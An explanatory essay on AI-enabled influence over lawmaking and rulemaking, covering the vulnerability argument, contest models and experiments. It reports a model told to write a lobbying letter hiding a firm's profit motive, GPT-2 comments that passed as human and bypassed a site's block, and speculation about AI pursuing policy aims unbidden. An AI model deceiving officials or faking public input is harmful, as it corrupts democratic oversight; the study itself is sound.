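# Can governments regulate AI that can influence how laws and rules are made?

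## How laws and agency rules are made, and where AI can influence them

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) the same way they regulate medicines, banks and power stations. A legislature passes a law, usually in broad terms, and an agency (a specialised public body with its own expert staff) writes the detailed rules and enforces them. Legislators and agency staff depend on outsiders for technical advice and some sense of what the public wants, and elected officials also need votes and campaign money. AI systems can now draft the advice, imitate members of the public and help to win votes, all for very little money.

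AI-enabled influence is the use of AI to change what legislators, regulators or the public believe or do about a law or rule, whoever directs the AI. According to the vulnerability argument, a government open to such influence may be unable to make or enforce rules against it. How far that is true depends a good deal on who decides at each stage of the process and what information they use.

### One rule, from proposal to enforcement

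US agencies publish an average of more than 2,000 final rules a year, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, issued one that bans fake consumer reviews. It is a useful example because it deals with faked opinions, including reviews written by AI. The preamble to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) explains how the commissioners developed the rule.

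In November 2022 the FTC published an advance notice asking whether fake and paid-for reviews were common enough to need a rule. It also wanted a rule because the Supreme Court had closed off one way of recovering money for cheated consumers in 2021, and a rule would speed up the other. Rulemaking also commonly starts with a new statute, an accident, a lawsuit, a petition or an order from the president, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). At this stage officials depend on other people's reports of what is going wrong. The FTC drew on its own past cases, figures from review sites, academic studies and journalism. People can use AI to add petitions and policy papers to these sources at almost no cost, or to produce what looks like a wave of complaints.

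Agency staff then draft the text. If the rule is "significant", the agency has to estimate its costs and benefits, and a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews the draft. OIRA generally finishes within 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). Expertise and staff time are scarce, and review time is shrinking for some rules. In an October 2025 memo described in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, OIRA's acting head promised to cut the maximum review from 120 days to 28 for deregulatory actions with a factual record behind them, and to 14 for repeals of rules deemed "facially unlawful". A hurried reviewer has more reason to rely on a ready-made analysis, or on an AI summary of one, and is less likely to notice what it leaves out.

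The FTC published its proposal in July 2023 and received 100 usable comments. The statute it was using also required it to offer a hearing, which ordinary rulemaking does not. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association with over 700 member companies, used the hearing to dispute the FTC's estimate that honest businesses would face only small costs. Its evidence was two surveys of its members, which drew 18 and 19 replies from firms it did not name. The presiding judge could not tell from this evidence whether costs would be minimal, and the Commission kept its estimate. The commissioners did drop a section on reviews that sellers move from one product to another, and they clarified or narrowed several provisions after reading the comments.

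A language model could have turned those 19 replies into a much more impressive brief, but they would still have been unrepresentative, which was one of the Commission's main objections. Invented replies would be harder to deal with, because officials could discount them only if they thought to check them.

The final rule came out in August 2024 and took effect that October. At a commission like the FTC, the members vote on rules, while at most departments a single political appointee decides. The law used to limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners, but the Supreme Court ended that protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). Anyone who wants to change a commission's vote now has more reason to try to influence the White House, which probably cares more about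 electoral support than about technical comments.

People harmed by a rule can sue. A judge then decides whether the agency followed the procedure, stayed within its statute and gave reasons that the record supports. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies on what a statute means, one of several changes traced in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Because judges work from the record and the parties' briefs, a well-funded opponent has reason to use AI long before any lawsuit to search a proposal for weak points and put each one into the record as an objection that the agency must answer. Answering objections is already slow. In Caputo's example, a recent revision of an air-quality standard changed one number, yet it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and required a 200-page preamble.

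Enforcement of the reviews rule was also slow to start. The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, fourteen months after the rule took effect. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes them as the first public enforcement action under the rule. The letters are not findings of liability, though a violation can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. According to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), they grew out of consumer complaints and information the companies had submitted. AI can be used to multiply or fake such complaints and to polish what companies submit, and the same small staff has to read both.

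### A comment is not a vote

Notice and comment is the US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and must consider them before deciding. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets anyone submit "data, views, or arguments". Courts require the agency to show that it considered and answered any comment that raised a significant issue, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a set of recommendations from ACUS, the federal advisory body on agency procedure. The Office of the Federal Register explains that an agency may not base a rule on how many comments favoured it and must reason from the whole record of data, expert opinion and argument.

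This limits the simplest kind of AI-enabled influence, the mass comment campaign, which is an organised effort to send an agency or legislature many similar messages. Extra copies of a message add almost no legal force. Balla and colleagues (2022), in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, concluded that such submissions were not a crisis for rulemaking, even after the millions of duplicate and falsely signed comments on net neutrality in 2017. But they wrote before ChatGPT, when software could group most campaign messages by their identical text, whereas a language model can word every message differently.

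A single comment with a new and well-supported argument can do more than all the copies, because the agency has to address it. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), the largest measurement of what comments achieve, covers 42.3 million comments to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. It used language models to match claims in the comments to agencies' replies and to the text of final rules. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Among comments matched to a provision that an agency had added, 26% contained wording that appeared in it, compared with 11% for modified provisions. Human reviewers upheld 80% of a sample of these labels. The figures for shared wording cover only comments that already matched a changed provision, so the odds for an ordinary comment are much worse, and shared wording does not prove that the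 comment caused the change.

Commenters also differ in how well they frame their concerns for agencies. Spangher and colleagues classed 63% of industry's claims as mainly economic and 67% of law firms' claims as mainly legal, while individuals' claims were spread across every kind of concern. Agencies have to address costs and legal authority, so officials must consider the kinds of arguments that industry and law firms tend to make. AI could narrow the gap by helping individuals write passable legal briefs, but it could also help law firms produce many more of them.

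Agencies can skip the comment stage for certain categories of rule, or when they have "good cause" to find that prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Of the 1,177 major rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025, GAO identified 128 that agencies issued without a prior proposal, many of them during the pandemic. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes much broader use of the exceptions since then. Courts sometimes object. In 2026 a federal district court struck down parts of an immigration appeals rule that the Justice Department had issued without prior comment, and the government appealed. When an agency skips this stage, large numbers of AI-written comments cannot delay the rule, but a good objection cannot improve it beforehand either, and private access to officials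 matters more.

### Congress and the European Union

A bill in Congress passes through similar stages, but legislators do not have to give anyone a reasoned answer. They rely on small staffs and on lobbyists who know the subject, and they read letters and calls as signs of what voters think. The number of messages therefore matters more than it does at an agency. A legislator can learn something about the next election from five thousand messages, but only if constituents really wrote them.

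In the European Union (EU), the Commission, the executive body, proposes nearly all laws, so influence over its first draft matters a great deal. Parliament and the member governments can then amend that draft, so anyone who failed to influence the Commission can try again with either of them.

| Stage | US agency rule | US bill | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Statute, president, petition or agency staff | Any member can introduce a bill; committee chairs mostly decide which ones advance | The Commission proposes |
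| Drafting | Agency staff, with White House review of significant rules | Members' and committee staff | Commission staff, usually with an impact assessment |
| Consultation | Public comments, with a duty to answer significant ones | Hearings and private meetings | Public consultation, then committees and working groups |
| Decision | Agency head or commission vote | Votes in both chambers, then the president's signature | Parliament and the Council of member governments agree on one text |
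| Court review | Procedure, legal authority and reasoning | Mainly whether the law is constitutional | The Court of Justice can annul the law |
| Enforcement | The agency, often through the courts | Agencies, states or private lawsuits | Mostly national authorities, with the Commission in some fields |

### Industry advice and regulatory capture

Regulators often depend on the industries they regulate for information. The FTC needed figures from businesses to know what compliance would cost. Regulators depend even more on AI developers, who have technical knowledge of their systems that few outsiders can match. Without that knowledge, officials may write a rule that demands something impossible or misses the danger.

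The same channel carries self-interested advice. The classic treatment of this problem is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which analyses regulation in terms of demand and supply. Industries want the state's power because it can improve their position, and the political process lets relatively small groups obtain it. In the standard example, established firms support strict licensing because it keeps newcomers out.

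Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts about AI companies' influence. Their paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, defines regulatory capture more broadly, as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from an industry's influence on its regulators. This excludes bad rules that no company sought and good rules that companies lobbied for, but covers weak or missing rules as well as excessive ones. The public interest condition is difficult to apply because people disagree about what AI regulation should achieve, so they will also disagree about whether a given law shows capture.

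Capture and AI-enabled influence only partly overlap. Companies can capture a regulator without AI, through private meetings and job offers. AI-enabled influence can also occur without capture by an industry, as when a foreign government uses AI to sway a vote on farm subsidies.

### Four routes

The most familiar route is persuasion, in which AI helps someone change what officials, legislators or voters believe. This can happen at any stage of making a law or rule.

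AI can influence a public body through the volume of requests it receives, without persuading anyone. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI causes and that strains a public body's capacity. The name comes from AI agents, which are systems built on language models that can use tools and carry out tasks with some autonomy. Flooding may be deliberate, as when an opponent wants to paralyse an agency, or it may come from thousands of people with real grievances who have found that a chatbot makes complaining easy. The remedies depend on whether requests have become more numerous or more complex. For example, a limit on submissions per person does not help if each submission is five times as long.

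A third way AI could influence laws and rules is by shaping the drafts and summaries that officials rely on. Spangher and colleagues note that at least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments. They also asked several models to critique 558 real sets of proposals and compared the critiques with people's comments. Where a model and a real commenter took a position on the same point, GPT-4o mini agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with labour unions 38%. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%. The models were also milder than people. About 5% of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of human claims. This is indirect evidence about summaries, since the models were writing their own criticism rather than summarising other people's comments, and newer models may behave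 differently. Still, an official who saw only the models' output would get the impression that the public was less divided.

Finally, someone can use AI to break into government computer systems and read a draft early, delete comments or alter a file. An intruder doesn't need to persuade anyone, so rules on lobbying or consultation do little to prevent this, and the defence is ordinary computer security.

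### Three actors

Any of these routes is open to an AI company defending its interests, to anyone else who pays for or downloads an AI system, and, in principle, to an AI system acting without instruction. The vulnerability argument differs in each case. An AI company has a direct stake in AI rules, privileged technical knowledge and access to officials. A landlords' association has no particular view on AI, but it can use an AI system to get much of the same writing ability for a dispute over housing law. An AI system acting on its own would have to pursue a policy outcome without being asked to.

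For this reason, evidence about one kind of influence does not easily apply to another. An experiment in which AI-written messages shift readers' attitudes measures persuasion, but does not show whether an official would change a rule that they must justify in court. An agency may receive a surge of AI-written submissions and still issue the same rule it would have issued without them. If an AI company's human lobbyists win a weaker law, that is evidence of the company's power and possibly of capture, but not of how AI can influence a legislature.

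The possibility that an AI system would act without instructions needs separate evidence, because a person's use of a capable tool does not show that the tool has aims of its own. In nearly all the surges that Schmitz and colleagues catalogued, people used a language model to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves. More autonomous use, such as agents navigating official websites, was "not yet evident". Their method could find only surges that officials or credible outsiders had already linked to AI, so it would probably miss a system that acted quietly and on a small scale.

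The bias that Spangher and colleagues measured is hard to attribute to any of the three actors. Nobody told the models to favour government over unions, and nothing suggests that the models were pursuing that goal. Lobbying disclosure would not catch this bias, but an agency might catch it by testing its summarising tool on old comments and comparing the summaries with the original texts.

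## The argument that a government open to AI influence cannot govern it

Most debate about AI regulation concerns what the rules should require. The vulnerability argument starts further back, with the people who would have to write the rules. In steps, it runs:

1. Making and enforcing rules takes decisions by people, and others can influence those people.
2. AI makes such influence cheap and effective.
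3. Those who control AI, or AI systems themselves, want weak rules on AI.
4. Nothing offsets their influence.
5. So rules on AI fail. Governments do not pass them, or pass versions that change little, or do not enforce them.

Companies have always lobbied against rules they dislike, but AI can also help with the lobbying itself, whereas a drug company's drugs do not help it lobby against drug safety rules. A bill to limit AI-enabled lobbying has to pass through the same committees and votes that such lobbying can affect, and so does any later bill to fix it.

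The strong form of the argument concludes that governing AI is impossible, while the weak form concludes only that it is harder, with rules that arrive later and do less. A single country with an effective, well-enforced AI law would be strong evidence against the strong form. The weak form is much more plausible, but it is easily left so vague that its supporters can cite almost any disappointing law as confirmation. Testing it requires a comparison, perhaps with the rules for another rich industry whose products cannot help write legislation.

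### Where the argument comes from

The security technologist Bruce Schneier gave an early version of this argument in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center. He uses "hack" for a move that follows a system's rules but defeats their purpose, such as a tax loophole or gerrymandering. People find hacks slowly because the search takes expertise, time and luck. AI could search much faster and in many more systems at once, while governments would still repair their rules at a human pace. Many repairs take years, though some are quick. In late 2017, when US taxpayers tried to avoid a new cap on deductions by paying their 2018 property taxes early, the tax authority ruled on the tactic before the year ended. Schneier argued that no existing system of government could cope with hundreds of new loopholes, let alone thousands.

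In this version, the legislature passes a rule and the companies it covers find loopholes faster than officials can close them, without having to persuade any official. Schneier was more hopeful about the long run. A legislator, a reporter or a watchdog group could run the same software on a draft tax bill and publish the loopholes before the vote. The danger would then be greatest during a transition, while older laws that had not been checked this way were still in force. Schneier thought hacks of the legislative process itself were a long way off, because AI would first have to model how people behave in groups.

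In *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems*, Sanders and Schneier (2021) sketched how someone might build such a model, representing a legislature as a network of senators, lobbyists and constituents linked by their communications. Software trained on past cases might infer a senator's undeclared position from the positions of close contacts, or estimate how likely a sponsor is to withdraw a bill if a particular lobbyist calls before the first hearing. Sanders and Schneier noted that many remedies for harmful AI depend on governments, which are themselves vulnerable. If an attacker could automatically disrupt any law aimed at it, AI hacking might become "fundamentally ungovernable". Governments would be racing an opponent that adapts automatically to each new defence, and they might have limited time to act.

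Sanders and Schneier expected a shortage of suitable training data to limit such systems. The shortage matters less now because a language model can read bills, hearing transcripts and donation records without a purpose-built dataset. Being able to read these records does not mean it can predict what legislators will do.

In *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) stated the strong form plainly, writing that any policy response would be "critically vulnerable to subversion or control by an AI hacker". By early 2023 ChatGPT was available to the public, and the *New York Times* had printed a letter from it opposing regulation of its own technology, in reply to an essay by Schneier and Sanders. Yet they recommended limits on campaign contributions and wider disclosure of lobbying, both of which need legislation. If the strong form were true, an AI hacker would defeat those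 bills as well. They avoided this contradiction by treating AI as a tool that people direct, mostly rich people, so that laws restraining human influence would also restrain AI influence. This is the weak form, with a warning that it could become the strong one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on hacking. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because states need them to pay taxes, work and serve in the army. Governments that rely on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to answer to them less. If AI came to do most of the work and generate most of the tax revenue, other governments could end up in the same position. Companies that profit from replacing people would also spend some of those profits on shaping policy and public opinion, and favorable policy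 would increase their profits further.

On this view, the usual checks can make things worse. For example, a government might tax AI companies and share out the money, which would protect people's incomes but leave them dependent on the state, with less economic power to hold it to account. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, but that it was still possible to intervene. The mechanism they describe depends on AI replacing human labour on a scale that has not yet happened, so it is more a forecast about future governments than a description of current ones.

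Opponents of regulation can also use the vulnerability argument. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could gain great power over politics and regulation, and adds that capture need not involve corruption. It treats this as one reason not to set up a central AI regulator. This reasoning is incomplete, because the same companies could also influence a private body that set standards for them.

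### Company influence and dependence on AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has in mind a strict international regime that would ban the training of AI models above a set amount of computing power, move most AI chips into monitored data centres and let countries check on one another. The paper lists fifteen developments that could take this option away. Most are technical, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them, but five are political.

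Two of those five bear on the vulnerability argument. Barnett expects AI companies to grow richer and more powerful, lobby against restraint and possibly use their AI to win over the public. Barnett also expects society to come to depend on AI in the economy, the armed forces and daily life. A table in the paper rates company influence as "reversible" and societal dependence as "difficult" to reverse, and lists the first as worsening the second.

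Barnett does not explain these two ratings, but they are plausible. A scandal or an election can cut a company's influence within a year. Dependence is different because it does not require anyone to lobby. If hospitals, the tax office and the army all ran on AI, and pension funds had invested on the assumption that it would keep improving, holding AI back would seriously disrupt public services and cause large pension losses, even if the government never met a lobbyist.

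Company influence alone gives little support to the strong form, because a bill that fails this year can pass next year, after public opinion has shifted or a committee chair friendly to the companies has retired. Influence could do permanent damage, however, if it delayed a rule until society could no longer afford to adopt it. The weak form, in which rules come late, would then become the strong one. It would be hard to tell when this was about to happen. Barnett found no clear "points of no return" and therefore advises governments to act early, for instance by tracking AI chips.

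Dependence on AI makes only some rules harder to adopt, though. It would make halting AI development more disruptive, which is Barnett's subject, but a hospital that uses AI to read scans loses nothing when a legislature makes AI companies disclose their lobbying. Even under the regime Barnett describes, people could keep using existing AI systems, which would reduce the disruption. Wider use also does not guarantee public support, since job losses and misuse could turn people against AI, as Barnett notes.

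### How well the premises hold up

In every system of government, others can influence the people who make the rules. How much this matters depends on what happens if nobody acts. A rule in force stays in force until someone changes it, so an industry that wants a law repealed has to win at every stage. Many of the rules people want for AI do not exist yet, so supporters of regulation have to win at every stage, and opponents can block a rule by winning at any one of them.

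Small effects can then add up. Suppose a bill must pass five stages, with an independent 80% chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is 33%. If lobbying lowers the chance at each stage to 70%, the overall chance falls to 17%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a modest amount of influence could block a good deal of legislation. Sanders and Schneier noted that spreading power among several institutions limits the harm from corrupting any one of them, but also gives an attacker more places to try.

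The claim that AI makes influence cheap and effective combines two claims. AI has made writing almost free, but text is only part of lobbying. Schneier and Sanders imagined AI not only writing opinion pieces and regulatory comments, but also identifying the members of Congress with the most power over a bill and calculating the donation needed to sway a committee member. John Nay was already testing a language model on related lobbying tasks in 2023. But someone still has to pay for the donation, and a model cannot offer an official a job or a relationship built over twenty years.

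Effectiveness is much less certain. In their 2021 paper, Sanders and Schneier conceded that generations of able people have failed to reliably get the political results they wanted, and that this difficulty may itself be a safeguard. But Schneier's *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?* predicts that AI will produce "micro-legislation", tiny units of law that are easy to overlook and don't depend on persuading many people. Such a clause works only if nobody notices what it does, so the defence is careful reading, which AI can also make easier.

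The premise that those who control AI want weak rules is roughly right about AI companies, though it would be more accurate to say that they want rules that suit them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that these companies have a financial reason to resist some kinds of regulation. Barnett adds that people who rise to lead an AI company tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect to gain enormously from it. But established firms can also gain from strict rules that keep newcomers out, as in Stigler's theory of regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies that theory to technology companies and argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, officials know less about it than the companies do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. A country could therefore have many AI laws and still have been unable to pass the ones its public most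 needed.

Controlling AI is also different from using it. Trade unions, publishers and safety campaigners can use AI to argue for strict rules, often with the same models that companies use to argue against them. A developer has a special advantage only if it keeps a better model for its own lobbying or trains its public model to favour its position. The surges that Schmitz and colleagues catalogued show no sign of AI systems pursuing weak rules for their own ends, but the argument doesn't depend on such systems because companies already have enough motive to seek weak rules.

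The remaining premise, that nothing offsets the influence, is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a case in which company money shaped both policy and culture for decades. It did, but governments still regulated tobacco. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress required warning labels the next year and later banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, although it did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products until 2009, 45 years after the report. Congress also passed the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, even though banks had many lobbyists, and in 2018 the banks got parts of it loosened. In both industries, harm that the public could see eventually outweighed the lobbying. These cases count against the strong form of the argument, but they fit the weak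 form well because the FDA's authority over tobacco came so late.

Someone who accepts the strong form can reply that AI is different because the regulated product is itself the means of influence, and because AI improves quickly. The first reason is less persuasive than it sounds, because broadcasters also sold a product that shaped public opinion, and the US government has licensed them since the 1920s. An AI company's opponents can also use its product to campaign against it, which a tobacco company's opponents could not do with cigarettes.

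How fast AI improves is a better reason for concern. A cigarette in 2009 worked much as it had in 1964, so what regulators had learned about it was still useful. An AI rule that takes five years to write may describe systems that nobody uses any more, and the tools for lobbying against it will have improved by then. A government might still catch up, but each year of delay would leave it further behind than it did with tobacco.

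*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster, with one change reinforcing another and almost no public opposition. Jedlička points out that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the loom-breakers did.

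Resistance does not always succeed, however, and Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. Jedlička also expects people whose jobs and investments depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it. Those voters would be an example of Barnett's societal dependence. An angry public may also demand a rule that does nothing about the actual danger. Even so, a large and growing opposition clearly offsets some of the influence, contrary to the premise that nothing does.

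Jedlička also notes that the EU and China have adopted binding rules on AI, while the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. A company that blocks a bill in Washington may therefore still have to obey EU law. This helps with consumer protection, where each government can act within its own market, but much less with the restraint Barnett has in mind, which would fail if even one major power stayed out.

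Those binding rules also show that the strong form is false in at least some places today. Its supporters can answer that legislators wrote the rules before AI was much use for lobbying, or that the rules do too little to count. The first answer turns the strong form into a prediction, and the second depends on what the rules achieve in practice.

### A contest between two lobbies

Some simple mathematics shows why cheap influence need not favour the stronger side. Economists use the word "contest" for a situation in which rivals spend effort to win a prize. The standard formula comes from Gordon Tullock's work in 1980, and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys its properties. If one side puts in effort x and the other puts in effort y, the first side's chance of winning is

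p = x / (x + y)

For lobbying, Corchón also reads p as a position on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0.83 can mean either that one side has an 83% chance of winning outright or that the law goes 83% of the way towards what that side wants.

The figures in this example are invented. An AI industry group has a budget of 10 and a consumer group has 2. At first, one unit of money buys one unit of effort. AI then makes effort ten times cheaper for one side or for both.

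| | Industry's effort | Consumer group's effort | Industry's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Tenfold fall in cost for both | 100 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Tenfold fall in cost for industry only | 100 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Tenfold fall in cost for consumer group only | 10 | 20 | 0.33 |

If costs fall equally for both sides, neither gains an advantage, because only the ratio between their efforts matters. Industry gains if it alone gets the cheaper tools, which might happen if a developer kept its best model to itself. The consumer group could gain more if industry already employed good writers and analysts, because AI would then add little to what industry could do.

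The table holds each side's budget fixed, but Corchón also solves the case where equal rivals choose how much to spend. In the simplest version, each of two rivals spends a quarter of what the prize is worth, whatever a unit of effort costs. If the prize is worth 100, each spends 25. Together they buy 50 units of lobbying when a unit costs 1 and 500 when it costs 0.1, but the odds are even in both cases. So AI could overwhelm an agency with submissions without changing who wins, which is the problem of agentic flooding. The model is a poor guide to actual amounts because real lobbyists usually spend a far smaller share of what is at stake, a puzzle that economists have discussed for decades.

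The reassuring second row of the table also depends on the choice of formula. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the difference between the two efforts decides the result:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k sets how much a given gap in effort matters. With k at 0.1, efforts of 10 and 2 give industry a chance of 0.69. If costs fall tenfold for both sides, the gap grows from 8 to 80 and industry's chance rises above 0.999. Under this formula, cheap AI for everyone would greatly help the richer side. Hirshleifer thought the difference form suited conflicts with imperfect information, in which a side that makes no effort can still keep something. Corchón considers the form problematic because measuring effort in cents instead of dollars changes the answer. Only evidence can settle which formula better describes lobbying.

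Both formulas leave out much of how officials behave, including their limited attention. Suppose an agency's staff have time to read 12 submissions. Before AI, that is everything the two groups send, but after costs fall for both groups, it is only a tenth. If the staff choose which submissions to read at random, the odds stay about the same, but if they phone people they already know instead, the side with better contacts wins.

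Officials may also discount messages that look suspicious. If they ignored nine out of ten of industry's messages, its effort of 100 would count as only 10, and its chance in the third row would drop from 0.98 back to 0.83. But they might mistakenly ignore a real person who had used a chatbot to tidy up a letter.

An argument is usually more effective if it reaches officials before they write the first draft. The formulas also describe only one round, while a real dispute has many. The loser can try again, but the winner may have more money to spend next time, as in the cycle that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

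### What the argument needs to be true

The vulnerability argument depends on several claims that researchers can test, at least roughly. The weak form requires that AI-enabled influence affect official decisions, by changing minds or using up officials' time. The strong form requires that nearly all of the claims below be true at once, and stay true while governments and the public adapt.

- AI-enabled influence changes what officials decide, and not only what people tell a survey. The best test would compare decisions by officials who received AI-assisted lobbying with decisions by similar officials who received the ordinary kind.
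- The side that wants weak rules gains more from AI than its opponents do. This requires data on who uses AI to lobby and how much it adds to what they could already do. If small groups gain the most, the argument loses much of its force.
- AI-written submissions arrive faster than public bodies can deal with them. Backlogs, response times and the number of significant comments left unanswered would all show this. An agency that received ten times as many submissions and still decided on time would be evidence against it.
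- Bills that AI companies oppose fail, or lose their main provisions, more often than similar bills about other industries. The comparison is essential, because most bills fail anyway.
- Public opinion, rival lobbies, courts and foreign laws do too little to make up the difference. One sign would be a long period in which most voters wanted stricter rules and legislators passed none.
- Society comes to depend on AI faster than governments can make rules for it. Researchers could count the public services that would stop without AI and estimate the cost of replacing it. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how complex legislation has become, how large a part AI plays in lobbying and policy work, and how far ordinary democratic methods still change what governments do.

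## Experiments on AI as lobbyist, persuader and imitation constituent

Researchers who study AI-enabled influence have mostly tested parts of the lobbying process, not its effect on official decisions. Some have had a language model do a lobbyist's paperwork, some have sent out letters written by a model as if they came from members of the public, and others have measured whether talking to a model changes people's opinions. Nearly all the subjects have been members of the public, and a change in someone's survey answers doesn't show that they would vote differently.

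The earliest of these experiments, from 2019 to 2023, used models that are now obsolete. AI can now write at least as well as it did in those experiments, but they are a weaker guide to how officials would react today, because officials now know that a fluent letter may come from a chatbot.

### Finding relevant bills and writing to their sponsors

Much of a lobbyist's routine work is reading bills to see which would affect a client. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) tested whether a language model could do this work. For each of 485 pairings of a company with a bill in Congress, Nay gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the bill's title, subjects and summary, and the company's description of its business. The model had to decide whether the bill might affect the company, explain its answer and rate its confidence.

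GPT-3.5 was right 75.1% of the time. Because most of the bills were irrelevant, answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9%, only about 20 pairings fewer. OpenAI's previous model scored 52.2%, so a single new release raised accuracy from well below that baseline to slightly above it.

The model then wrote to the sponsor of each bill it had classed as relevant. One letter was for Alkermes, a drug company, about a bill that would have required Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, to negotiate drug prices. The letter warmly supported the negotiations, which would probably have cut the company's income. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and that the letter should hide this aim by giving broader reasons for its requests. The second letter still praised the bill, but asked that negotiators consider what companies spend on research,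 manufacturing and marketing.

Nobody tested these letters on a legislator, so they are not evidence that AI can persuade one. The accuracy figures are also out of date. Nay used only bill summaries and expected much better results with more data about each company. Current models can read a whole bill along with a large file of company records.

A lobbyist who knows that a bill matters also needs to know whom to approach. Sanders and Schneier worked out what data a system would need to help with that. They model a legislature as a network of n people, with p facts about each relationship, such as how often two people talk. Those facts fill a table of n × n × p entries, and recording m facts about each person adds another n × m. Congress has 535 voting members, so ten facts about every pair would take about 2.9 million entries, without including any lobbyists. Many of those entries would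 be blank or guessed, because public records cover votes and donations but few private conversations.

Software trained on such a network could make predictions that a lobbyist could act on. For example, if two legislators with little in common kept behaving alike, the software might infer that they were quietly in contact, and a lobbyist who could not get a meeting with one could approach the other. It might also identify the state where a bill had the best chance of passing, so that its backers could introduce it there first. Sanders and Schneier described a second format, an ordered list of actions such as the steps a bill has gone through, which software could use to forecast later events. They were describing what someone might build and did not test whether it would work.

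The more recent DOCKET benchmark, by Spangher and colleagues, compared models' criticism of proposed rules with people's comments. Between 65% and 82% of the models' styles and ways of framing an argument matched those of a real commenter on the same proposal, but only 18–30% of their claims did. People concentrated on the provisions they cared about, commenting on 46% of all provisions, while the models commented on 78–99%. About 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's. Fewer than 1% of GPT-5 mini's claims drew on personal experience, compared with about 6% of people's.

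Telling a model to write as a trade union or a business changed the side it took more than the arguments it used. Giving the model facts from other comments raised the share of GPT-5's claims that matched a real claim only slightly, from 18% to 25%.

A comment with a low match may still be good. More than half of the models' claims made a new point on a topic that people had raised. An agency has to answer a significant new argument whoever thinks of it, so some of these claims might have been worth more than a repeat of what people wrote. Others were probably padding, and the benchmark does not separate the two. It also used other language models to do the matching. It ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, so newer models may well do better.

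The results still suggest that such a tool would be more useful to organizations with their own evidence than to individuals with only general objections. The models lacked specific facts, which a company could supply from its cost figures or a union from its accident reports. The tool could express an individual's general objection well, but it would not add the missing facts.

### Passing as a member of the public

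In 2019 Idaho wanted federal permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (Weiss, 2019) used the public consultation on this plan to test whether machine-written comments could pass as the public's. Weiss further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 states, after changing the place names to Idaho ones. The model generated 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

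A simple program submitted the machine-written comments over four days. The website blocked the program's internet address after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Machine-written comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the government received. Weiss put the cost at less than $100.

Weiss then paid online workers to sort comments into human and machine-written ones. The 108 who passed a test on easy examples were right 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. They classified 69% of the machine-written comments and 67% of the real ones as human. Some of the real comments looked fake because they still contained "Insert Comment Here", probably left over from a campaign's template.

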